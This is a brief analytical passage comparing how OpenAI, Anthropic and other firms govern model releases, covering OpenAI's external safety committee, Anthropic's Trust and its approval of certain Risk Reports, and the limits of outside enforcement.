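In all five cases, the company's executives make the first decision. OpenAI differs in having a committee above them that isn't part of the company's own board and can stop any release on safety grounds. Anthropic's Trust is somewhat similar, since its trustees come from outside the company and help choose directors. But Anthropic needs the Trust's approval only for Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk analysis.

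Anthropic's arrangement covers only one case, but anyone can read when the Trust has to approve a report. Reviewers at Anthropic therefore know that most launches won't need agreement from anyone outside management. OpenAI's committee is more powerful, but it may have the right to approve every launch or only the right to object, and reviewers there can't look up when it has to be asked.

Microsoft suffered little for bypassing the shared safety board in India, which is a warning for both companies. OpenAI's committee has better legal backing because two attorneys general could enforce its authority. But they can act only if they find out that the company has bypassed the committee, and the people most likely to know are the committee's members and OpenAI's staff.
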